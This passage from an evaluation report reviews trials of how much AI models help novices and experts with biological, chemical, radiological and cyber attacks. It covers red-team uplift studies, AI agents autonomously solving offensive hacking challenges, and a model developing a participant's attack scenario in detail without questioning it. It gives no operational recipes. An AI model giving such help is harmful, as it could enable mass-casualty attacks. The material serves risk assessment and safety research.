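| Field | Model-assisted plans with instructions rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
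| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological plans were rated expert-level almost equally often, but only the radiological ones passed the test for uplift. So an expert-level rating is a poor guide to how much the model helped. Gupta and colleagues don't explain why the radiological field stood out, but they recommend investigating it. Amazon changed the model before release, and in follow-up tests it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

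AI may still have helped where the finding was "no material uplift", because the test is strict. The revised chemical plans, for example, improved on practical matters other than the science. But some of the improvement in revised plans could come from extra time, since the third group had four more hours on the second day as well as the model, and no group revised its plans without AI. The radiological result avoids this problem because the test also required plans written from scratch to improve.

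The trial can't show whether novices or experts gain more from AI, because Gupta and colleagues deliberately left out experts. They argue that experts can already plan such attacks, so including them would make it hard to separate AI's help from their existing ability. But a control group of experts without AI would solve this, just as a control group does for novices. Their stronger reason is that most AI companies' safety policies focus on whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat, which a trial of experts wouldn't test.

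Amazon also left out complete beginners in three of the four fields, assuming that someone with no technical education couldn't act on the model's advice. This is the same idea as the prediction that people with some practice gain most in a laboratory. The trial offers no evidence for that idea because Amazon assumed it when choosing participants.

### Biologists with PhDs

Anthropic's recent trials have mostly involved people with more training. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. It has not yet settled how much they help experts.

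In a safety test reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence to write a full protocol for a difficult piece of published virology in 16 hours. The marking scheme included 18 critical points, and a mistake on any one would have made the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
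|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six who had only the internet. So people with a PhD still gained from AI on a long, specialised task, unlike the best support agents and the best writers, who gained nothing. But the groups were small and their conditions varied. The biologists with Opus 4.5 had four days to use their 16 hours, while the others had three, which may be why the Opus 4.5 group did better than the group with the newer Opus 4.6.

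AI reduced the average number of critical failures per protocol from 6.6 to 4.3, but no one wrote a protocol that would have worked. The best one had two critical failures. Even someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic describes as difficult for experts too.

The agent did about as well as the biologists who used the same model, although it had more tools in its five runs. This suggests that a general PhD added little to what the model could write by itself. If so, a novice who let the agent do the writing might have done nearly as well as the biologists, and would have gained more because a novice starts lower. This is a guess, since no novices took part.

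In a second trial for the same system card, ten PhD-level biologists, also without a background in weapons, had 16 hours with the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders judged that no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. In some cases the model developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it. By contrast, specialists in fields such as virology and biodefence, whom Anthropic had asked to probe the model, produced largely feasible scenarios.

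This doesn't show that the specialists gained more, because the difference may come from what they already knew. Anthropic says that experts can find credible ways to cause such harm without the model. Most of the specialists rated the model as saving meaningful time, but none gave it the highest rating, which was for help that only a few of the world's experts could provide. Several independently said that the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this could be an illusion, because people find it harder to notice mistakes outside their own field.

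In a later test, for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave five teams 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a PhD-level biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. The specialists kept a small advantage because they could spot technical problems missing from the model's output.

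This would be good evidence of levelling if the same teams, or similar ones, had also done the task without AI. They did not, so we don't know how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. Seven of the nine participants who were asked said the task would have been impossible without the model. If that is true of both kinds of biologist, there may have been little gap to close.

The same system card supports the idea that error detection matters. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while others carried the mistakes into their plans. The model was overoptimistic at first but readily revised its plans once someone objected. Anthropic's evidence is reviewers' comments, though, not a count of errors by skill level. The samples were also small, with only three chemists rating the model's help with chemical weapons, for example.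 Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a score of zero. The LessWrong review agrees with Anthropic's overall conclusion but criticises the company for relying on so few experts and for not asking outsiders to check its assessment of these risks.

### Why the ratios can't be compared

These results don't show whether AI helps more with questions than with plans, because they measure different things. The 4.16 for Zhang and colleagues' novices is a ratio of odds on difficult test questions, from a starting accuracy of about 5%, while the 2.53 for Anthropic's planners is a ratio of marks on a plan. A larger ratio for novices also doesn't show that AI helps them more than experts, since novices tend to have larger ratios simply because they start lower.

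The comparison groups also differ. Amazon and OpenAI compared using the model with using the internet, and Gupta and colleagues note that Meta's safety policy counts existing AI in the baseline. Anthropic measures uplift relative to what people could do with the tools of 2023. A fair comparison between novices and experts needs the same task, model and control condition for both groups, as in OpenAI's trial. It also needs no difference in refusals between the groups, which that trial did have.

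### Hacking trials that report results by skill

Hacking has better evidence on skill, because researchers have based trials on "capture the flag" challenges, in which participants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Finding the text proves that they broke in, so no expert has to grade the result.

Meta ran one of the first such trials on Llama 3 405B, a model it released in July 2024. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, in which 62 Meta employees spent an hour on one challenge without AI, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half had a technical background but no such expertise. They could use search engines for both challenges.

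RAND's trial for the AI Security Institute was larger and used newer models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues randomly gave half of 157 participants AI tools such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three attacks, each made up of linked steps. The researchers compare novices with "technical participants", who included people with some background in cybersecurity but were below the level of expert hackers.

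| Trial | Measure | Less-skilled group | More-skilled group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Phases of the attack completed | 22% more with AI | 6% fewer with AI |
| Wan and colleagues | Time per phase | About 9 minutes less | About 2 minutes less |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Completed the easiest attack | 18 points more with AI | 5 points more with AI |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Speed of those who finished a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

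All four comparisons favour the less-skilled group, as predicted for routine attacks. But neither trial found a statistically significant gain for either group on these measures. In the RAND trial, the 13-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Its standard error is up to about 16 points, assuming all 157 people attempted the easiest attack and the groups were equal in size.

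Meta's trial design also favoured the novices, because everyone worked without AI first and a beginner is likely to learn more from an hour's practice than an expert. Wan and colleagues list this practice effect, time pressure and participants' reluctance to interrupt the model as reasons why their results may not reflect the effect of AI. Even with Llama 3, no novice finished either challenge. One expert complained that the model was good at suggesting what to do next but poor at identifying a specific way in.

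In the RAND trial, AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think that AI gave novices basic skills or the motivation to continue, more than it helped them carry out the later steps. Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks, with or without AI, so results on those attacks could not show whether AI had brought novices closer to success. Safeguards also hindered the participants with AI, half of whom met at least one refusal.

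Before any of these trials, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre raised the concern in 2024 that AI might help less-skilled attackers, as Wan and colleagues note. The direction of the results is consistent with that concern, but chatbots in 2025 had not yet been shown to be able to guide a novice through a difficult attack.

### Hacking competitions

Hacking competitions have more participants or more time, but they lack random assignment. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 people in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges and recorded how they used an AI assistant. Skilled participants wrote detailed prompts and got further. Less-skilled participants wrote vague prompts and often repeated the same question until an answer looked right. But some people with little or no knowledge of hacking used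 the assistant as a tutor and solved challenges they could not have solved otherwise.

Tang and colleagues found that people with little hacking skill but a lot of AI experience had competitive scores, while those with moderate hacking skill and little AI experience solved few challenges. This agrees with the trial of students learning about language models, where skill with AI also seemed to matter more than knowledge of the subject. But Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by asking how many security challenges people had solved with AI, so anyone rated as highly experienced must already have had some practice at hacking.

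Two reports on a much larger contest reached opposite conclusions about which teams gained most from AI. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition on the Hack The Box platform, 120 teams used AI agents with human oversight and 958 teams were human-only. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI teams' advantage in solving challenges was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) instead reports sizeable productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less-skilled ones.

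The two articles appear to emphasise different measures, but both have the same weakness. Teams chose whether to enter with AI, so the AI teams may have been more capable to start with. If the ranks are the teams' places in the contest, they also include any help from AI. A team that would have come last without AI may rank in the middle with it. Comparing teams of equal rank is then little help in finding who gained, because those teams are not equally skilled.

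### When the model carries out the attack

In most of these trials, people used the model as an adviser. In the university contest, Tang and colleagues also ran AI agents on the same challenges without human direction. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams, and its model usage cost $96. The researchers conclude that the people had often been the bottleneck, since the agents wrote their own prompts and ran their own tools.

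The RAND team retested its own challenges with an agent. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. These included the ones that nearly every participant had failed despite having eight hours and a 2025 chatbot. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

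This is stronger evidence for levelling than the trial. A novice who could not complete the harder attacks in 2025 could now do so by installing a program and typing a simple request, and a more technical user would get much the same result, so the gain is largest for whoever could do least without AI. However, the researchers gave the prompts, and a real novice might give up at the installation or fail to restart a stuck process. Also, one model built on an earlier model's progress on the same system, so not every run started from an untouched target.

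Models became much better at hacking within two years. In 2024, Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 attack a test computer by itself 85 times, and every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2025 models began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience, up from less than one year's in 2023. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task that models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, models in December 2026 would reliably complete hacking tasks about ten times as long as the August 2025 chatbots in RAND's trial could.

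Computing power can also substitute for the user's skill. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks and found that letting a model process ten times as much text improved its results by up to 59%. The person running the model needed more money to get this improvement, but no particular technical knowledge.

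Fast feedback explains much of the difference between hacking and biology. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting a step right on each independent attempt. If it can see each failure and try again, it has a 97% chance of succeeding within five attempts. Without feedback, its chance stays at 50%. In a hacking challenge, the agent can usually see at once whether an attempt has worked, without the user's help. An agent writing a biological protocol gets no such feedback, so the user has to catch its errors.

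These challenges test only half of the prediction, because the target systems were passive and no one was watching for an intruder. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, who can detect an attack and respond to it. They also point out that AI may be helping defenders. An agent can't simply keep trying against active defenders, so experts may still have a clear advantage in those conditions, but none of these trials has tested this.

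### Evidence from real attacks

Real attackers use AI, but records of their attacks provide little evidence about who gains most. Anthropic studied people who had used AI for cyberattacks and scored how much risk each one posed, partly by how much AI had helped them. The share it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of a year to 56% in the second. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

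Other causes would produce the same numbers. Skilled attackers may have started using AI later than unskilled ones, the models may have improved for everyone, or Anthropic may have become better at finding serious cases. To show who gained, the records would need to include what each attacker could do before using AI, which an AI company can rarely know. The records also include only detected attackers, and skilled attackers are probably better at avoiding detection.

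## Hands-on laboratory work: tacit knowledge and noticing wrong advice

A hacker can carry out a whole attack from a keyboard, but a biological attack also requires laboratory work. Many biosecurity researchers find this reassuring because, they argue, laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that a chatbot can't pass on, so a novice would fail even with a perfect plan. If they are right, novices' large gains on written biology questions are weak evidence of the danger from novices, and the third premise fails for biology.

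### The argument from weapons programmes

The argument comes largely from scholars who studied how states build weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, draws on interviews with American nuclear weapons designers, who relied on judgement they had learned from colleagues and from test explosions. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of an American one, and its makers had detailed information from spies, yet the project took longer than the original, partly because of the time needed to produce the nuclear material. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a generation of designers retired without training successors, later designers would partly have to reinvent the weapons.

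Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) make a similar argument about biology. Vogel found that skilled scientists often struggled to repeat published experiments without help from someone who had already done them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared state programmes, including the Soviet and Iraqi ones, with that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. In her account, money and published information mattered less than a stable team whose members taught one another. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientifically trained members, but its biological attacks in the 1990s are not known to have killed anyone.

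If trained people with money failed, novices should find the work even harder. But the state programmes wanted weapons they could produce in quantity, store and deliver, while a lone attacker might settle for much less. These cases also predate language models, which can suggest a fix within seconds when someone describes a failed experiment.

### SecureBio's reply

In October 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, published an article by scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate how long a beginner needs to learn each:

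| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no manual covers | Years |

According to Jia and colleagues, the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills. They accept that a lack of expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but say a person may not need such judgement to cause harm. As evidence that ordinary people can learn the basics, they note that American institutions awarded roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering organisms.

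Those students had teachers, equipment and classmates, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks matter most, so the numbers are weak evidence about a person learning alone. The learning times are also estimates from experience. But the main disagreement is over which skills an attack requires. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wrote mostly about expert judgement and teamwork, while Jia and colleagues write mostly about the basics, so both sides could be right about the skills they discuss. Outsiders can't easily judge what the simplest routes require, because proving it in public would mean describing those routes.

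A trial can at least measure how far novices get with basic laboratory work, and whether AI takes them further.

### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues ran the largest such trial, in the summer of 2025, for the research nonprofit Active Site. The 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions each, or about four weeks of full-time work. They had an equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols or equipment instructions. They chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group's models ran without the usual safety classifiers. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the target.

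Three of the five tasks formed a "core" series that resembles making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the materials were low-risk and the virus could not reproduce by itself. The main question was how many people would complete all three.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Core: growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
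| Core: joining pieces of DNA (cloning) | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing the harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Extension: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2% (4 of 77)** | **6.6% (5 of 76)** |

AI made no detectable difference to the main result. In a survey, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events) had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would succeed, but both groups did worse than that. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes for METR that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

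The trial contradicts the forecast more firmly on absolute gain than on relative gain. The forecasters expected AI to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, which is outside the 95% confidence interval for the actual difference (10 points worse to 7 points better). But they also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the interval for the ratio (0.24 to 2.62). With only nine successes in total, one or two people could have reversed the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

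The same few people tended to succeed at all three core tasks. At the rates in the table, about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would have finished all three if success on each task had been independent, well below the actual shares. Part of this overlap came from the rules, which let participants try to produce the virus only after they had grown cells. But it also suggests that a minority of novices were much more capable than the rest, and we can learn little about them from an average.

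### Signs of a modest gain

The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and the difference was largest for growing cells. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded at growing cells with AI and 63% without, which is a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, so this is moderate evidence at best. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

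Because the numbers were small, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. A large effect therefore looks unlikely for these AI models and users, and there may be no effect.

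The AI group's advantage was more consistent in partial progress. Hong and colleagues split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the share of people who reached each step was larger in the AI group, except for the last step of cloning. People with AI were more likely to begin a task and usually got further before giving up or running out of time. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into success, or might stop at the same step as everyone else.

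The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. But they couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. Righetti thinks many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

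The organisers had expected growing cells to be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the people without AI managed it. Cloning requires much more analysis at a computer, and more than four-fifths of both groups failed at it. These results fit Jia and colleagues' argument that novices can pick up some manual skills quickly, and they suggest that manual skill was not the only thing holding novices back.

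### Whether more experienced novices gained more

Hong and colleagues also checked whether AI's effect differed with people's biology experience. They could check this only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the other main tasks. They found no significant difference, which is weak evidence that none exists.

The researchers scored each participant's experience from 0 to 30. For each standard deviation of extra experience (just under five points), AI's effect on the odds of success was about a third smaller. The confidence interval runs from two-thirds smaller to a third larger, so the trial is compatible with AI helping the least experienced participants much more than the others or somewhat less.

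If anything, the estimate suggests larger gains for the least experienced. This is weak evidence against the prediction, based on the five questions about tasks, that people with some practice would gain more than complete beginners. But the trial admitted only novices, and 84% of them scored 10 or less on the 30-point scale, so the analysis compares people who knew almost nothing with people who knew slightly more. It can't show what AI would do for a laboratory technician or a doctoral student.

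### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a smaller test from the Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Over three days, each person tried to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein, and anyone who failed could try again.

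| Result | Internet and AI (5 people) | Internet only (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 | 2 |

If AI had made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least as large as the first attempt's, in the same direction, about a quarter of the time. After two attempts, the groups differed by only one person. Staff also stepped in when participants got stuck, for instance by helping them write another prompt, so the pilot doesn't measure what either group could have done alone.

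The researchers put more weight on their observations than on the scores. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem, but its long, detailed answers slowed people down.

They also noticed that the task was too easy to reveal much, since most of the internet group finished it with some help. They suggest adding obstacles to a future trial, such as missing materials or mislabelled samples. A mislabelled sample would directly test whether people notice that something is wrong, which neither trial set out to measure.

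### Why the cloning attempts failed

Hong and colleagues originally recorded that 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials for the cloning task and that 56 of those 60 requested the right ones, but only 12 people succeeded. It looked as though AI had solved the intellectual part of the problem and most of the failures came from poor manual skill.

In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND, showed that this was largely wrong. They went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and recorded what each person used in their last attempt. Many people whom the original analysis had counted as right had requested a range of DNA pieces that included the correct ones, but then used the wrong ones.

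| Outcome of the cloning task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces with the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method, but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 made a mistake that manual skill could not have fixed. The other 29 had a workable combination of materials and method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Choosing the pieces is done entirely on a computer, and a chatbot ought to help most with that kind of work.

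The table shows what people did, and some may have misread good advice, but the conversations show that the models often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had also found in their own analysis that models frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with AI sent in their first request sooner than people without it, but both groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates.

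Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. The second improvement should matter most to novices, who, unlike experts, often don't know what information to give a model.

The 41% may overstate how well novices would do if everyone had good advice. People who picked the right materials may have been more careful or able in general, and so more likely to succeed in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues call it a possible upper figure because nobody can know whether the others would have made some later mistake. One of them, Nelly Mak, also co-wrote SecureBio's article on tacit knowledge, so the two critiques aren't independent. But the recoding relies on notebooks and didn't require guessing what participants were thinking.

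### Noticing a wrong answer

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can reject a bad suggestion and ask a sharper question, while novices may lack the knowledge to do either. The notebooks are consistent with this. Dozens of people went into the laboratory with the wrong materials, much as many consultants handed in GPT-4's wrong answer to the business case. Many novices in the trial of biology questions also seem to have misjudged the advice they got, but by overruling answers that were right.

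Some errors in advice are easier to catch than others. If the advice mentions a red button that the machine doesn't have, anyone can see the mistake, and the worst result is confusion and lost time. A wrong piece of DNA looks the same on a list as the right one, so the user discovers the mistake only after days of work, if at all.

Feedback doesn't necessarily solve this. In the cloning task, participants could send off up to four samples a day for each product, see within 24 hours whether the DNA was correct, and try again as often as they liked. But a novice learns from a failed result only that something went wrong. The cause might be the choice of materials, the method or poor technique, and a novice who blames their technique may repeat the same wrong plan more carefully.

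Participants did seem to notice that the AI's help was poor. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that it was helping, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. People who used AI more were not clearly more likely to succeed in growing cells, so heavier use doesn't seem to have made up for poor advice.

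None of this measures how much better an expert would have been at spotting the errors. The best evidence on that from hazardous work is still the comments of Anthropic's reviewers. A cheap test, requiring no laboratory work, would be to show experts and novices the same transcripts from the Active Site trial and ask them to mark the wrong advice.

### Whether better models close the gap

Whether better models will help novices catch up depends on what experts have that novices lack. Laboratory work adds a term to the earlier formula for checking an AI's answers, namely h, the chance of carrying out correct instructions successfully:

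chance of success = h × (a + (1 − a) × e)

The chance that the AI is right is still a, but e now covers both noticing a mistake and correcting it. The table uses invented figures for two extreme cases. In the first, experts and novices are equally likely to carry out correct instructions successfully (h is 80%), but experts notice and correct 80% of the AI's errors and novices none. In the second, each group notices and corrects half of the errors, but h is 80% for experts and 40% for novices.

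| What sets experts apart | AI's advice is right | Novice succeeds | Expert succeeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing errors | 50% | 40% | 72% | 32 points |
| Noticing errors | 95% | 76% | 79% | 3 points |
| Hand skill | 50% | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Hand skill | 95% | 39% | 78% | 39 points |

Better models nearly remove the expert's advantage in noticing errors, much as they shrank it in the earlier 20-step example. The expert's advantage in hand skill remains. The improved model raises the expert's chance of success by 18 percentage points and the novice's by 9, so the gap between them widens, although the expert is still exactly twice as likely to succeed.

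The cloning results suggest that novices lacked both. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48% had a workable plan, and 41% of those carried it out successfully. If a better model had given all 60 a workable plan and 41% had still succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That is a third of the whole AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group, but more than half of the 60 would still have failed. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore have good reason to expect larger gains from newer models, but their figures are also consistent with hand skill remaining a substantial barrier.

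That barrier may not be fixed. The AI group took less time than the internet group to learn to grow cells, so advice may shorten the practice that people need. Models that examine photographs reliably could also point out to a novice what an expert would notice. Hong and colleagues mention another possible change, tools that automate laboratory work and so reduce the need for manual skill.

Models are also gaining some of the judgement that experts use when results are unclear. Early tests of image-reading used figures scientists had selected for publication, which are cleaner than everyday results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw data, meant to cover the failed experiments and ambiguous images found in real laboratories. OpenAI reports improvements between two of its 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6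 Astra, but says they still fall short in some areas.

Deciding what to do next is harder for them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. Each agent saw what the scientists had known at the time and had to commit to the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often already had the necessary knowledge.

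An expert could supply such a hint and a novice probably couldn't, so an expert may still get much more out of the same model on open-ended research. One weakness of the marking is that it rewards agreement with the laboratory's actual decision, when another choice might have been as good. The tasks also come from frontier research. Someone following an established procedure would face fewer such decisions, and if Jia and colleagues are right about the simplest routes, an attacker might face few of them.

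### The missing trial of experts

As of early December 2026, no published trial seems to have compared experts given AI at the laboratory bench with experts working without it. Measuring a skill gradient requires results for both novices and experts, each with and without AI, and laboratory trials have covered only novices, so nobody can yet say whether novices or experts gain more from AI in hands-on biology.

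The closest evidence is about working scientists. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. That fits the idea that hands-on work limits what AI can add, even for people who already have the manual skill. But the report doesn't compare these scientists with similar scientists working without AI. Hong and colleagues cite demonstrations in which AI systems worked successfully with trained researchers, and suggest that the researchers' ability to judge AI's suggestions may explain why the novices did worse. Those demonstrations used different tasks and models from the novice trial, as well as different users, so we can't tell from them whether expertise made the difference.

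Righetti argues that researchers should start piloting expert trials now. He does not think money is the main obstacle. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading set of biology test questions, but it took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models during it. Experts are also harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research that could help an attacker requires closer oversight.

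Extending Active Site's method to other skill levels, such as PhD students, would be a simpler first step and would avoid most of these problems. Active Site wants to do this, and the low-risk tasks and scoring rules already exist. PhD students might score near the maximum on some of those tasks, though, and a trial would then need harder tasks or need to measure speed and the number of failed attempts.

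## Turning gains by skill into estimates of risk

Even if someone ran the missing trial and found that experts gain more than novices from AI in the laboratory, AI might still add more danger through novices. The argument's fourth premise, that a larger gain means a larger risk, leaves out how many people each group contains, how many of them want to cause harm, and how much harm they could do.

### The formula

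For any group, the risk that AI adds is roughly:

added risk = number of people × share with intent × rise in the chance of success × harm if they succeed

The trials measure only the third term. It has to be the absolute gain, because the formula counts extra successes.

A rough calculation from an online discussion in 2026 shows how much the other terms can matter. It assumes that the United States has 300 million people, 200,000 of whom have a doctorate in biology. If one person in a million would kill millions given the chance, there are 300 such people in the whole population, but on average 0.2 among the biologists. The table combines these numbers with the gains from the earlier five-step example.

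| Group | People with intent | Gain from AI | Extra successes expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 300 | 2.9 points | 8.7 |
| Experts | 0.2 | 26 points | 0.05 |

The experts gain nine times as much, but the novices add about 170 times as many successes. A gain of only 0.017 percentage points, or about 1 in 6,000, would be enough for the novices to add as many successes as the experts. No realistic trial could detect a gain that small. If novices finish the project 0.24% of the time without AI, as in the example, the trial would need more than a million people in each group. So on these assumptions, a trial that finds no measurable gain for novices is not evidence that they add less risk than experts.

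The one-in-a-million figure doesn't affect this comparison, because it applies equally to both groups. It does affect the total risk, and nobody knows the true figure.

### Changing the assumptions

Experts may be more likely than other people to attempt an attack. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that in any year, people with a doctorate in laboratory biology are about 30 times as likely to try to make a viral weapon as people without a science degree. He reasons that they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to expect success. With that ratio, the experts in the example add 1.6 successes, less than a fifth of what the novices add. If each expert's attack also did ten times the harm, the experts would add almost twice as much risk as the novices.

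People who worry most about experts often cite two historical cases. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and investigators came to suspect Bruce Ivins, who researched anthrax at an army laboratory. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members included trained scientists, spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction and turned to sarin, a nerve gas, after its biological weapons failed.

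An insider like Ivins already has the training, the material and a place to work, so a chatbot could do little to raise his chance of success. Insiders may therefore account for much of the existing risk but little of the risk that AI adds. Aum Shinrikyo had intent, money and some training, but lacked particular knowledge that a good adviser might have supplied. If AI raised one such group's chance of success from 5% to 35% (invented figures), that would add 0.3 expected successes, about six times as many as AI adds among all the experts in the table.

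The cases also provide little evidence about novices with AI, because before language models, almost anyone who got far with a biological weapon needed training or had to recruit people who had it.

### The number of steps

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled who would be behind a harmful biological release that requires several independent steps. In their model, a few actors have a lot of power (roughly, skill and resources), many have little, and more power raises the chance of success at each step. They found that a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become more likely to be responsible. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one matters most.

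In the five-step example, without AI, novices pass each step 30% of the time and experts 80%. Suppose novices with intent outnumber experts with intent by 100 to 1. Experts then account for 57% of the successes, but if the task had two steps, novices would account for 93%. An AI that took over three of the steps could therefore make novices the main source of danger without improving their skills.

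Montague (2023), in a reply, says Sandberg and Nelson argued that weak actors together make up most of the danger. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, that holds only when there are few steps. Montague thinks that making a biological agent with very severe consequences would take a research programme large enough for intelligence agencies to notice, so governments should concentrate on looking for such programmes. If so, the harm term in the formula would be larger for organised groups and states than for individuals of any skill.

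### An estimate for three groups

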